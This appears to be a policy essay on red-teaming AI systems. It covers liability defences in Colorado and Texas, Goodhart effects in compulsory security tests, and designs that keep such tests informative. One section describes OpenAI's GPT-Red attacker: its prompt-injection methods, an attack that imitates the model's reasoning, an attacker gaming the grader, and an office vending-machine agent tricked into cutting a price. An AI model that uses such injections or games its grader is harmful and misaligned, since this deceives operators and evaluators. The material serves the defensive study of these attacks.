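Legislators can make written findings less risky for companies by protecting those that find and correct their own violations. Colorado and Texas both wrote red-teaming into such a defence, though Colorado has since repealed its version.

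Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered discrimination by AI systems that help decide on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. According to a summary by the insurance publisher IRMI, a company had a defence against the attorney general if it found and fixed a violation through red-teaming, feedback it had encouraged, or internal review. The company also had to follow a recognised risk-management framework, such as NIST's framework combined with an international standard, and had to prove that it met these conditions.

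The company had to cure the violation of the act, which could be broader or narrower than the problem its testers had found. If a red team discovered that a hiring tool had unlawfully rejected 300 applicants, correcting the tool would stop further violations, but it is unclear from the summary whether the company would also have had to reconsider those applicants. The summary includes no deadline for the cure and no requirement to retest. To use the defence, the company would also have had to prove how it discovered the violation, which might have meant giving up privilege over the red-team report.

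No company ever used this defence, because Colorado replaced the act in May 2026, before it was due to take effect on 30 June. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) reports that the new law dropped the defence. The new duties begin on 1 January 2027, and a federal court order temporarily bars the attorney general from starting enforcement.

According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the replacement instead requires the attorney general to give a company 60 days' notice and a chance to cure an alleged violation, if a cure is possible. The company gets the same 60 days whether or not it red-teamed its system. National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) adds that this right excludes knowing and repeated violations and ends in 2030. A company that ignored its red team's report might therefore lose the right to cure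 because it knew about the violation, while a company that had never tested would keep it.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which took effect on 1 January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI with intent to cause certain harms, such as encouraging suicide or discriminating unlawfully. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through testing, including red-teaming, even if it doesn't follow a recognised risk framework. It can also rely on outside feedback, on following state agencies' guidelines, or on an internal review, but the review counts only if the company substantially complies with such a framework.

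The Texas defence does not expressly require the company to cure what it discovers. A separate provision requires the attorney general to give notice and wait 60 days before suing. The attorney general cannot sue if, in that time, the company cures the violation named in the notice, documents how it did so and makes any changes to its policies needed to prevent another.

| Provision | What the company must do | In force in December 2026? |
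|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 defence | Discover and cure a violation of the act, and follow a recognised framework | No; repealed before it took effect |
| Colorado, 2026 right to cure | Cure the alleged violation after 60 days' notice | Not yet in practice; the duties begin on 1 January 2027 |
| Texas, discovery defence | Discover a violation, for instance by red-teaming | Yes |
| Texas, right to cure | Cure the violation named in the notice within 60 days, document the cure and prevent a repeat | Yes |

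None of these provisions protects a company that holds an exercise and finds nothing. Colorado's 2024 defence would have protected companies that found a violation and fixed it, but only if they also followed a framework. The Texas defence requires only that the company find the violation. A company that cures its violation within the 60 days cannot be sued and never needs the defence, so the defence is most useful to a company that found a violation and failed to cure it in time. A court might deny the defence to such a company by treating its continued use of the system as evidence of intent, but the wording gives the company an argument.

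Neither state's law would help the hypothetical developer decide whether to record the help-desk finding. A help desk that gives a stranger a password does not violate either law, so the developer would have no violation to discover or cure.

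## Why exercises that must be passed stop finding weaknesses

American law gives the hypothetical developer little reward for finding its own weaknesses. Suppose a regulator also forbids the developer to release its next model unless a simulated attack ends with no serious findings. The company can meet this condition by repairing its weaknesses or, usually more cheaply, by steering the testers towards systems that have none.

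This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government relies on them to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its best-known wording in a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is too strong as a prediction, since learner drivers aim to pass the driving test and their results are still some evidence of how well they drive. It also doesn't explain how becoming a target makes a measure worse.

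### Repairing what the testers will see

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described a mechanism for this in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the same hours, a stronger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the others. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores may get better scores but less curious pupils, even if no teacher cheats. The employer may therefore do better with a weak reward, or a flat salary, even when it has a good measure of one task.

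The same reasoning applies to a security team choosing what to repair. Write *v* for the expected loss that a repair prevents, and *b* for what the company gains from having one finding fewer in a compulsory exercise. Repairing a weakness inside the exercise's scope is worth *v* + *b*, but repairing one outside it is worth only *v*. The company will repair weakness 1, inside the scope, before weakness 2, outside it, whenever

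*v*₁ + *b* > *v*₂.

Suppose weakness 1 would cost the company $10,000 in expected losses and weakness 2 would cost $200,000. With nothing at stake in the exercise, *b* is zero and the team repairs weakness 2 first. If finding weakness 1 in the exercise would delay a release at a cost of $1 million, repairing it is worth $1.01 million, so the team repairs it first even though weakness 2 is far more dangerous.

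Suppose a system has 100 weaknesses, 20 of them within the exercise's usual scope, and the company has the resources to repair 30. The testers find all 20 within the scope.

| Repairs | Left in scope, so found | Left outside the scope | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| All 20 in scope, then 10 others | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Spread evenly: 6 in scope, 24 others | 14 | 56 | 70 |

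If the company spreads its repairs evenly, the exercise works as a sample. An official who sees 14 of the 20 weaknesses in scope still open can correctly infer that about 70 per cent remain in the whole system. If the company repairs everything in scope first, the same inference gives zero, although 70 weaknesses remain. The testers are equally skilled in both cases, but in the second their results no longer show how many of the other 80 weaknesses remain, because the company knew which 20 they would examine.

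A rule that requires zero findings would also pass one company and fail the other for its 14 findings, though each has 70 weaknesses left. The company that failed would probably choose its repairs differently the next year.

### Narrow scopes, expected visits and familiar scenarios

A company can usually find good reasons to narrow an exercise. A developer might exclude its training cluster because a crash would cost millions, and its cloud supplier because the supplier refused to take part. Each exclusion is reasonable, but together they could leave the testers with only the systems that are easiest to defend. This can happen without planning if the company resists exclusions less firmly when they make the exercise easier.

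Advance notice can change behaviour even when nobody intends to mislead. Inspectors from the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, arrive without warning, but staff know when they are in the building. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared Medicare patients admitted during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after, at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. Of those admitted during inspections, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, against 7.21 per cent in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment for patient differences, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 800 admissions. The gap was larger in major teaching hospitals.

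The difference disappeared after the inspectors left. Staff probably took more care while being watched, though the study could not identify what they did differently. Patients did benefit, but an inspector who assumed that week was typical would have slightly overrated the hospital. The bias was small, perhaps because the hospitals had no time to prepare. An AI model that recognises a test has similar notice, and a developer that knows the date of its exercise months ahead has much more time to prepare.

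When an exercise is repeated, participants can prepare without advance notice by reading last year's scenario. Every year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, runs a stress test that estimates how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala studied four rounds of published results in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (2015). For banks that took part in both 2013 and 2014, projected losses in the two years were almost perfectly correlated. Losses under the different scenarios of the 2014 test were also highly correlated, so the second scenario added less information than one might expect.

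This doesn't prove that banks gamed the test, because a bank's loans change slowly and a sound bank should get similar results two years running. But a predictable result gives a supervisor little reason to change their mind, whatever the cause. It also lets banks work out which kinds of loan the next test will penalize and move their risks into kinds it penalizes less.

AI red-teaming may be repetitive even when the scenario changes if the same people do the testing. Spelda and Stritecky point out that repeated rounds don't necessarily cover more ground if the developer keeps choosing its red team the same way.

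### The guards who saw the attack plan

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. On 26 June 2003 its guards faced four mock attacks in a test. Live tests at the site cost $50,000 to $85,000 each, so planners relied mostly on computer simulations and used live attacks to check a few of them. The simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of the four attacks. The guards won all four, which made the site manager suspicious.

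The site belongs to the US Department of Energy (DOE). According to its Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), two of the guards had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. The order of the attacks was secret, but somebody who had seen the simulations could recognise from certain early events which attack was beginning. Both guards denied that seeing the simulations had affected what they did. The inspectors concluded that nobody should rely on the results.

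The manager had reason to be suspicious only because he could compare the result with the simulations. Without them, four wins out of four would have looked like excellent security. Developers and regulators rarely write down what they expect a red team to find, so they have no such warning when a result is too good.

The inspectors also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described improper practices that went back to the mid-1980s, under a series of contractors:

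- Managers told guards which building and which wall the attackers would choose.
- Better-prepared guards took the place of colleagues on the roster.
- Six or seven extra armed guards waited on stand-by who would not normally have been available.
- Guards disabled the laser equipment that registers hits, by removing the batteries or smearing the sensors with mud or Vaseline, so that nobody could "kill" them.

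The inspectors found these accounts credible but had no documents to confirm them. Two employees of the contractor, Wackenhut, denied passing on secret information. They said a guard might mistake ordinary training for a leak, because both the training and the tests concentrated on the site's most vulnerable areas. Even if this explanation was untrue at Y-12, good preparation for likely attacks and improper preparation for a particular test can look the same to the people being trained.

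#### A test in the patrol car

Y-12 had another compromised test nine years later. In July 2012 intruders reached the building that holds its highly enriched uranium, and the next month DOE inspectors came to examine the guards. The evening before the guards' written knowledge test, an inspector noticed a copy of it in the patrol car of the supervisor escorting him.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) traces how the test reached the guards. The inspectors had emailed the test, with answers, to the site's main contractor and to federal officials so that they could check it for accuracy. Federal officials often lacked the detailed knowledge to do this, and the one at Y-12 didn't think it was his job. The main contractor forwarded the test to the company that employed the guards. An officer there emailed it to shift captains as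 a study aid, warning that it would not be a good idea for a guard "to have these in hand during an audit", and it spread from the captains to the guards.

Everyone involved testified that they had not meant to cheat. The inspector general doubted this but had no direct evidence against it. The officer said his warning had meant only that the material was restricted to guards. Whether they meant to cheat hardly matters to a regulator who wants to know what the guards understand, because guards who have seen the answers will do well either way. The inspectors suspended testing and rewrote the questions.

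The July intrusion had already exposed faults that a written test could barely have detected. An earlier review by the inspector general had found incompetent responses to alarms and broken security equipment that nobody had repaired. Nothing shows that preparing for tests caused these faults, but such problems can grow while a site does well on whatever its inspectors usually measure.

### When the tested company supplies the tester

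Wackenhut also helped plan the 2003 tests in which its own guards were the defenders. A similar conflict arose at America's commercial nuclear plants in 2004, when the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, hired Wackenhut to provide the mock attackers for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's exercises. Wackenhut already supplied the guards at about half of the plants, so in many exercises it would employ both the attackers and the defenders.

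The arrangement is not evidence that any attacker held back. The Commission designed and judged the exercises, which limited what a friendly attacker could do. But Wackenhut stood to lose business if its guards did badly, and it would be hard to tell whether an attacker had climbed a fence a little slowly on purpose. A plant's critics could therefore reasonably discount a good result, even if everyone had acted properly.

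AI developers more commonly hire and pay an outside firm themselves. This can weaken an exercise even if every tester is honest. Suppose ten firms offer red-teaming, with detection rates from 10 to 60 per cent, and a developer has to produce a clean report. The developer can rehire the firm that found the least last time, and doesn't need to ask anyone to hide a finding. It may sincerely believe that this firm was the easiest to work with. Firms with low detection rates will then win more business, although their clean reports are weak evidence that a model is sound. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in the next section, tested what happens when somebody else chooses and pays environmental auditors.

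### Staff who fear reporting failure

Even a well-designed exercise depends on what people write down. Suppose an analyst at the developer in our example noticed the testers only because a colleague had mentioned them over lunch. She loses nothing by admitting this if the exercise is for learning. But if the company's release depends on detecting the attack, she has a reason to log the detection without mentioning the tip, and she may not have to lie, because nobody may ask how she noticed.

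Wackenhut had a financial reason to fear failing at Oak Ridge, because part of its fee depended on how the Department of Energy (DOE) evaluated its work. A 2005 DOE inspection found that some guards had signed attendance rosters for refresher training they never received. It also found evidence that excessive overtime had left some guards unable or unwilling to complete their fitness training. Nobody established that the fee caused either problem, but a manager could easily show an inspector a full roster, while fatigue among the guards was harder for the inspector to detect.

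The table shows how much of the damage honest people can do.

| Route to a clean result | How it happens without dishonesty | When it becomes dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowed scope | Each exclusion has a good reason | The company excludes a system that it knows to be weak, or hides the exclusion |
| Advance notice | Staff take more care when they expect visitors | Somebody leaks details that should be secret |
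| Tester chosen and paid by the company | The company prefers testers who cause little trouble | The tester softens or withholds findings |
| Repeated scenarios | The company repairs what last year's testers tried | Seldom, since the scenarios are no secret |
| Training on the test | Staff practise published or likely questions | Staff practise from questions they should not have seen |
| Fear of reporting failure | Staff stay silent about things nobody asks them | Staff falsify a record |

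A regulator that looks only for fraud will therefore miss much of the problem. It could investigate the hypothetical developer and find that everyone had told the truth, but the test result would still provide little evidence about the company's security.

### GPT-Red and fitting a model to its attacker

AI developers deliberately train their models on tests, because a successful attack can be used to make the next model more resistant. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published effort of this kind. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models, mainly with prompt injections, which are texts that get a model to follow instructions it should ignore. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides the instructions in something the model reads during a task, such as an email or a web page. In a direct injection, the user types the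 instructions in to override rules set by whoever runs the service.

In each round of training, GPT-Red receives a scenario, a goal such as stealing private data, and one place where it may insert text. It tries attacks on a defending model, sees how the model reacts, and submits a final attack. GPT-Red earns a reward if the final attack succeeds within the rules, and the defending model earns one for resisting and for completing its original task. Both models learn from the outcome, so each faces a stronger opponent in later rounds. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and used GPT-Red again to measure how resistant GPT-5.6 had become.

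The improvement on direct injections looks very large. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, fails on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections. One type of attack imitates the model's own reasoning, so that the model mistakes the planted instructions for its own thoughts. This attack succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against GPT-5.1 but succeeds less than 10 per cent of the time against Sol. GPT-5.1 is a fair baseline because OpenAI trained it before any precursor of GPT-Red was in use.

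These figures come from the attacker that supplied the training material, so they cannot by themselves show whether Sol resists attacks in general or has only learned to resist GPT-Red. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a single defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When they trained only the attacker and left the defender unchanged, it got better at beating that defender but did worse against others. In an earlier OpenAI paper, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues noted that an automated attacker often learns a fairly small set of tactics. A model hardened against such an attacker might resist those tactics but few others. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against a varied group of defenders, which rewarded it for looking for each one's particular weakness.

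The attackers also learned to exploit the scoring. In one example, the defender was told never to use emojis, symbols or pictograms, and the attacker asked it to reply in Chinese. An ordinary Chinese answer would have made the automatic grader record a violation, giving the attacker a "success" that revealed nothing dangerous about the defender. OpenAI uses automatic checks to reject invalid attacks, but Wallace and colleagues describe ambiguous cases like this as common tricks. Anyone counting an automated attacker's findings needs to know how many are of this kind.

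#### Which tests separate robustness from fit?

An improvement is more likely to be real if it persists when the attack, task or attacker changes. OpenAI's own results allow part of this comparison.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% succeed against Sol | GPT-Red also supplied the training attacks |
| New indirect injections by GPT-Red, in scenarios it had not trained on | 3.77% of attempts succeed against Sol | Same attacker |
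| Strong attacks and whole areas of work that OpenAI left out of training | Resists more than half, and up to 89% | OpenAI chose what to leave out |
| Human attacks from a 2025 competition | Resists all of them | The humans wrote them for older models |
| Jailbreaks that develop over a long conversation | Sol is about as resistant as GPT-5.5 | OpenAI is still revising the test |

The best evidence of robustness comes from the attacks and tasks that OpenAI left out of training. For one test, OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also left all software tasks in which the model acts on its own out of the robustness training. The model still became more resistant to attacks in those tasks, so it must have learned something more general than a list of known attacks. The scores on these tests are far below the 99.95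 per cent for direct injections, but OpenAI deliberately picked harder attacks, so we can't tell from the difference how much of that figure comes from fitting the model to GPT-Red.

Outsiders have to trust OpenAI's account of what it left out of its training data. Spelda and Stritecky observe that outsiders cannot verify that a test is new to a model if the developer does not fully disclose the training data.

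The perfect score against human attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 by replaying texts people had written to attack earlier models. A person who could see GPT-5.6 refuse and then try something else would be a harder test. GPT-Red does adapt its attempts to the model, so its 3.77 per cent success rate for indirect attacks, reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), is more informative. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, at least one in a set of 20 would succeed about 54 per cent of the time. TechRepublic cautions that the 3.77 per cent figure is not the probability of a real breach, and that independent testing is still needed.

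The long-conversation test is the most relevant to Holmström and Milgrom's argument. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that Sol performs much like GPT-5.5 on this test when run without the extra filters that protect the public service. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on long conversations, on images and on getting models to give forbidden help. So Sol improved greatly against the attacks GPT-Red had trained on more, but hardly at all in long conversations. It didn't get noticeably worse there, so there is no sign that the new training weakened it. A developer could still mislead a regulator by reporting the prompt-injection results as evidence of resistance to misuse in general.

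The same document includes a test that became less informative as models improved. GPT-5.1 scored 0.649 out of 1 on a set of known injections delivered through connected services such as email. GPT-5.5 and Sol both scored 1.000, so the test cannot measure any difference between them. It could still show whether a later model had become worse, but another perfect score would give a regulator almost no new information.

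GPT-Red is nonetheless a strong attacker. In the competition's scenarios it found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of cases, against 13 per cent for the human participants. After practising on a simulation, it also attacked a real AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. A model that resists an attacker this strong has probably become safer against many weaker ones. But Wallace and colleagues warn that people may still think of situations or kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses, and a determined criminal would look for those.

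### What is missing for AI

None of these cases shows what happens when an AI developer has to pass an exercise. OpenAI built GPT-Red to improve its models, and no regulator had made a release depend on beating it. The guards, hospitals and banks faced official tests, but their work is different from AI development. The legal duties are also too new to have a long record. The AI Office began enforcing the EU's rules in August 2026, and the audits under the Illinois law do not start until 2028.

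To test whether compulsory AI exercises stop finding weaknesses, a researcher would need to compare several years of each company's results in its usual exercise with its results against unfamiliar attacks over the same period. Companies would be getting safer if both found fewer weaknesses over time, but only learning to pass the exercise if the fall appeared in the usual exercise alone. Until somebody collects such figures, the argument about AI rests on evidence from the other industries and on a model of incentives.

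The comparison could mislead in either direction. An AI developer has its own reasons to fear the theft of its weights, so its *v* in the formula above is large, and it may care more about unexamined weaknesses than a guard contractor does. But delaying a major model could cost the developer hundreds of millions of dollars, so its *b* may be larger still.

### Preparing for a test also repairs real faults

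Compulsory exercises can still improve safety, because each of the 20 repairs inside the scope removes a real weakness. The threat of failing may also persuade the company to pay for more repairs. Suppose it pays for 45 instead of 30, and repairs all 20 weaknesses in scope and 25 others. That leaves 55 weaknesses instead of 70. The exercise has made the system safer, even though the testers find nothing and their report is useless as a measurement.

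Security teams can point to real benefits of this kind. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using automated red-teaming to find and patch working attacks on its web-browsing agent before criminals used them. Patients admitted during a hospital inspection were slightly more likely to survive. Wackenhut's explanation at Oak Ridge would also have been a good one if true, since guards should practise defending the places attackers are most likely to choose.

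Preparing for a test reduces risk more when the test's scope covers the most dangerous weaknesses. In the example, all 100 weaknesses were equally likely to let an attacker in. Suppose instead that the 20 in scope account for 60 per cent of the risk and the other 80 account for 0.5 per cent each. A company that makes 30 repairs, starting with the weaknesses in scope, leaves 35 per cent of the risk. Spreading the repairs evenly across all 100 would leave 70 per cent, so preparing for the test is the right policy when the scope is this well chosen.

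The benefit also depends on whether the company fixes the general weakness or only the instance the testers found. A help desk that has learned to recognise the script last year's testers used may pass the next exercise but remain vulnerable to anyone with a different story.

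## Keeping exercises informative when results have consequences

The hypothetical help desk would find it harder to rehearse if someone else chose the testers, the date and the story the testers told on the phone. These changes cost money, and some are dangerous. The best evidence that any of them works comes from an experiment on factories in India.

### Testers the company does not choose or pay

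Since 1996, the most polluting factories in the state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. The regulator can disqualify auditors who file false reports, and no firm may audit the same factory more than three years in a row. But factories paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the work at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking the samples.

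Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for two years at a random half of 473 factories. They made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
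- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. The new rules cut these false readings by about 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. Factories under the new rules then polluted less, and the dirtiest ones made most of the reductions.

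The equivalent for AI developers would be a regulator that assigns red teams and pays them from a fund that all developers pay into. A developer could then no longer rehire whichever firm found the least last time. The Gujarat auditors cost nearly twice the usual price, not counting the repeated readings, but even a doubled red-team fee would be small compared with the cost of delaying a major model.

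The experiment tested the four changes together, so their separate effects are unknown. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor assigned at random still can't do the work if the fee doesn't cover it, and a few repeated readings won't deter an auditor whose leniency brings in clients. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but this comparison was not randomised.

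The scheme would be harder to apply to AI, partly because few teams can imitate a criminal syndicate attacking an AI company. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and choosing a firm at random doesn't change much when there are only two. Checking the testers would also be harder, because a red team that reports no findings leaves nothing to measure again, as an engineer can with a chimney ten days later. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, but it would need some way to tell whether a report with no findings reflected a secure company or a poor red team.

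### Surprise and scopes drawn by lot

A company that knows the scope in advance gains *v* + *b* from a repair inside it but only *v* from one outside, where *v* is the expected loss prevented and *b* the benefit of one finding fewer. Suppose the regulator instead draws the scope by lot after the company has made its repairs, and every weakness has the same chance *s* of falling inside it. Every repair is then worth

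*v* + *sb*.

Since *sb* is the same for all repairs, the company does best to start with the repair with the largest *v*, as it would if there were no exercise. With the earlier figures ($10,000 and $200,000 in expected losses, and $1 million for a finding) and *s* at 20 per cent, the two repairs are worth $210,000 and $400,000, so the company repairs the more dangerous weakness first.

The lottery also makes the exercise a fair sample again. Suppose a company has repaired 30 of 100 weaknesses. If the lottery puts 20 of the original 100 in scope and the testers find every one that remains, they will find 14 on average and usually between 10 and 18, regardless of which 30 the company repaired. The regulator could also make the servers that hold model weights more likely to be selected, which would give the company more reason to secure them.

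Keeping the date unannounced helps for similar reasons. In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance even under the new rules, and Duflo and colleagues note that a factory could run its pollution-control equipment just for that day. The engineers who repeated the readings came unannounced. The small effect of unannounced inspections in American hospitals also supports keeping the date secret.

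Defenders may shut down a service in response to a surprise exercise, so it needs a small control team like those in European finance. Changing the scenarios each year also makes results harder to compare. If findings fall from 14 to 8, the new scenario may have been easier. The regulator could repeat half of the exercise each year and change the rest, which would also help to show whether the company had merely learned the test.

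### Rewards for findings and penalties for hiding them

Suppose a testing firm expects $100,000 in profit from a developer's next contract, and reporting a successful theft of the weights would lower its chance of winning that contract by 30 percentage points. Reporting the theft would then cost the firm $30,000 in expected profit. A bonus of more than $30,000 for each serious finding would make reporting the theft more profitable than hiding it.

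A bonus for findings also tempts testers to exaggerate, much as OpenAI's automated attackers learned to trick their grader. The Gujarat bonus was better designed because it rewarded auditors for reports that matched a second measurement rather than for reporting more pollution. A red-teaming bonus could similarly depend on a second tester reproducing the finding and independently judging it serious.

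The company's own incentives matter too. Let *P* be what it loses by reporting a serious finding, *Q* the penalty for hiding one, and *c* the chance that the regulator discovers the concealment. If only money counts, the company gains by hiding the finding whenever

*P* > *cQ*.

If reporting a finding would delay a release and cost the company $1 million, and the regulator discovers one concealment in ten, the penalty for concealment has to exceed $10 million to deter it. If the delay would cost $100 million, the penalty has to exceed $1 billion. If reporting cost nothing, even a modest penalty would be enough. This is the argument for penalising concealment and late repair instead of the finding itself. Not penalising findings would also make staff less afraid to admit that they noticed an attack only through a tip.

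The findings from Gujarat are a reason not to abolish penalties for bad results. The regulator there reserved its harshest penalties for factories that polluted far above the legal limit, and those factories reduced their pollution most. Without penalties, truthful reports might have done very little to reduce pollution. Penalties for bad results seem to do less damage when the company can't influence the tester, so a regulator should probably make testers independent before it penalizes bad results.

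Some disruption to the company is also unavoidable. If testers reach the model's weights, the regulator may have to make the company disconnect a server that customers depend on, even if it imposes no fine. The regulator can let the company reconnect the server as soon as a retest shows that the weakness is fixed, so that the amount of disruption depends mainly on how long the weakness lasts.

### Separate exercises for learning and for certification

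A company could hold learning exercises, whose results nobody may use against it, and separate certification exercises that determine whether it meets a rule. Staff would have little reason to hide mistakes in a learning exercise, and testers and defenders could work together openly.

The main objection is that the regulator would then see only a rehearsed performance. The hypothetical developer could hold four private exercises, learn which stories its help desk believes, and take the official test when it was ready. The developer would fix some real faults this way, but the official result would overstate how well the help desk handles a story it hasn't heard before.

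Choosing the official scenario at random would weaken this objection. The regulator could also see the dates, scopes and number of serious findings from the private exercises, if it agreed not to penalise companies for those findings. If the private exercises found twelve serious weaknesses in March and the official one found none in April, the regulator could ask for the retests of those twelve. Companies might doubt that the agreement would hold after a scandal. In the United States, they would also worry that someone suing them could obtain the records. A regulator that wants private exercises to be candid will therefore have to accept knowing less about them than it would like.

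### Measuring whether an exercise still finds things

When an exercise finds fewer weaknesses than it did last year, either the defences have improved or the testing has got worse. Two measurements can help a regulator tell which.

#### Planted weaknesses

Before the exercise, someone independent of both the testers and the defenders plants ten weaknesses, such as a forgotten account with an old password, a storage server that too many people can read, or a credential left in code. If the testers find four of the ten, their estimated detection rate is 40 per cent. If they also find 12 real weaknesses, the estimated total of real ones is 12/0.4, or 30, so about 18 remain unfound.

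Ten planted weaknesses is a small sample, and finding four of them is consistent with a detection rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. In the earlier Bayes calculation, a clean result from testers with a 40 per cent detection rate would lower the chance of a serious weakness from 30 to about 20 per cent. Across that 12 to 74 per cent range, the remaining chance could be anywhere from 27 down to 10 per cent. If testers found 40 out of a hundred planted weaknesses, the range for the detection rate would narrow to between 30 and 50 per cent, though planting that many convincing ones would take a lot of work.

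The estimate assumes that planted weaknesses are as hard to find as real ones. People tend to plant the kinds they already know about, which the testers probably know about too, so the measured rate is likely to be too high. The testers must also be unable to tell planted weaknesses from real ones. A real intruder could use a planted weakness, so each one should lead to a harmless marker file and be removed afterwards.

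Planted weaknesses can also reveal concealment. Suppose the regulator knows of ten planted weaknesses, the testers' logs show that they found four, and the company's report lists three. One finding didn't reach the regulator. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012) that proposes a similar check, in which an employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. Duflo and colleagues didn't need to do this in Gujarat because pollution varies on its own.

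#### Two independent teams

The other method needs no planting. Two teams test the same system separately, and somebody compares their lists. Suppose the first team finds 20 weaknesses and the second finds 15, and 6 appear on both lists. The first team found 6 of the second team's 15, so its detection rate is about 40 per cent. If its 20 findings are 40 per cent of the total, the total is 50:

estimated total = (20 × 15) / 6 = 50

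Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different weaknesses out of an estimated 50, so about 21 remain unfound. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The estimate is rough when the overlap is small. With five shared findings instead of six, the estimated total would have been 60, and with seven, about 43.

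The method assumes that the system doesn't change between the tests, that every finding is real, and that somebody can tell when two reports describe the same weakness. It also assumes that a weakness found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. This assumption fails when the teams have the same training and tools. If shared methods had raised the overlap from 6 to 10, the estimate for the same system would have been 30 weaknesses in total, with only 5 unfound.

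Even two teams with nothing in common will share more findings than the formula assumes if some weaknesses are easier to find than others. Suppose a system has 10 easy weaknesses, each of which a team has a 90 per cent chance of finding, and 40 hard ones, each with a 10 per cent chance. On average each team finds 13, of which about 8.5 are shared. From that overlap, the formula estimates a total of about 20, which would leave two or three unfound, but more than 30 actually remain.

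The estimate can also be too high when the teams' scopes differ, because a team that attacks the network and a team that deceives the staff will share few findings however thorough they are. When both teams have the same scope, the errors mostly make the estimate too low, so a regulator should treat it as a minimum. An estimate of 21 unfound weaknesses is a good reason to keep testing, but an estimate of two is only mildly reassuring. The main cost of the method is the second team.

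Planted weaknesses are more useful when an exercise is repeated over several years. Suppose testers find 40 per cent of the planted weaknesses and 12 real ones in the first year, which gives an estimated total of 30 real weaknesses. In a later year, they find only 4 real ones. If they still find 40 per cent of the planted weaknesses, the estimated total has fallen to 10 and the company has become more secure. If they find only 10 per cent, the estimated total has risen to 40, and real findings fell because the testing got worse.

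### Government-led and continuous testing

Government testers don't depend on the developer for their next contract. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports their published finding that jailbreaks got "answers that should have been prevented". This shows that government testers will publish unfavourable results, but because the testing took place under voluntary agreements, it doesn't show how a company would behave if its release depended on the results.

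Changing the tester also doesn't make a test better at predicting what happens outside it. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel of Stanford University explains that evaluations are less accurate for systems of several agents than for single models.

Continuous testing removes the gaps between exercises when no one is checking a company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to match the frequency of checks to how fast things change. Auditors would examine a company's governance in depth at intervals, review it again after a major release or serious incident, and run automated checks continuously on things that change daily, such as a filter's settings. The automated checks should detect it if someone switches off a safeguard the week after an audit.

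Automated checks soon become familiar, and human testers who stay for years may become friendly with the people they test. Even a continuous programme therefore needs new testers and occasional surprises.

### The embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this. Such evaluators could see a company's ordinary work as well as the exercises it prepares for.

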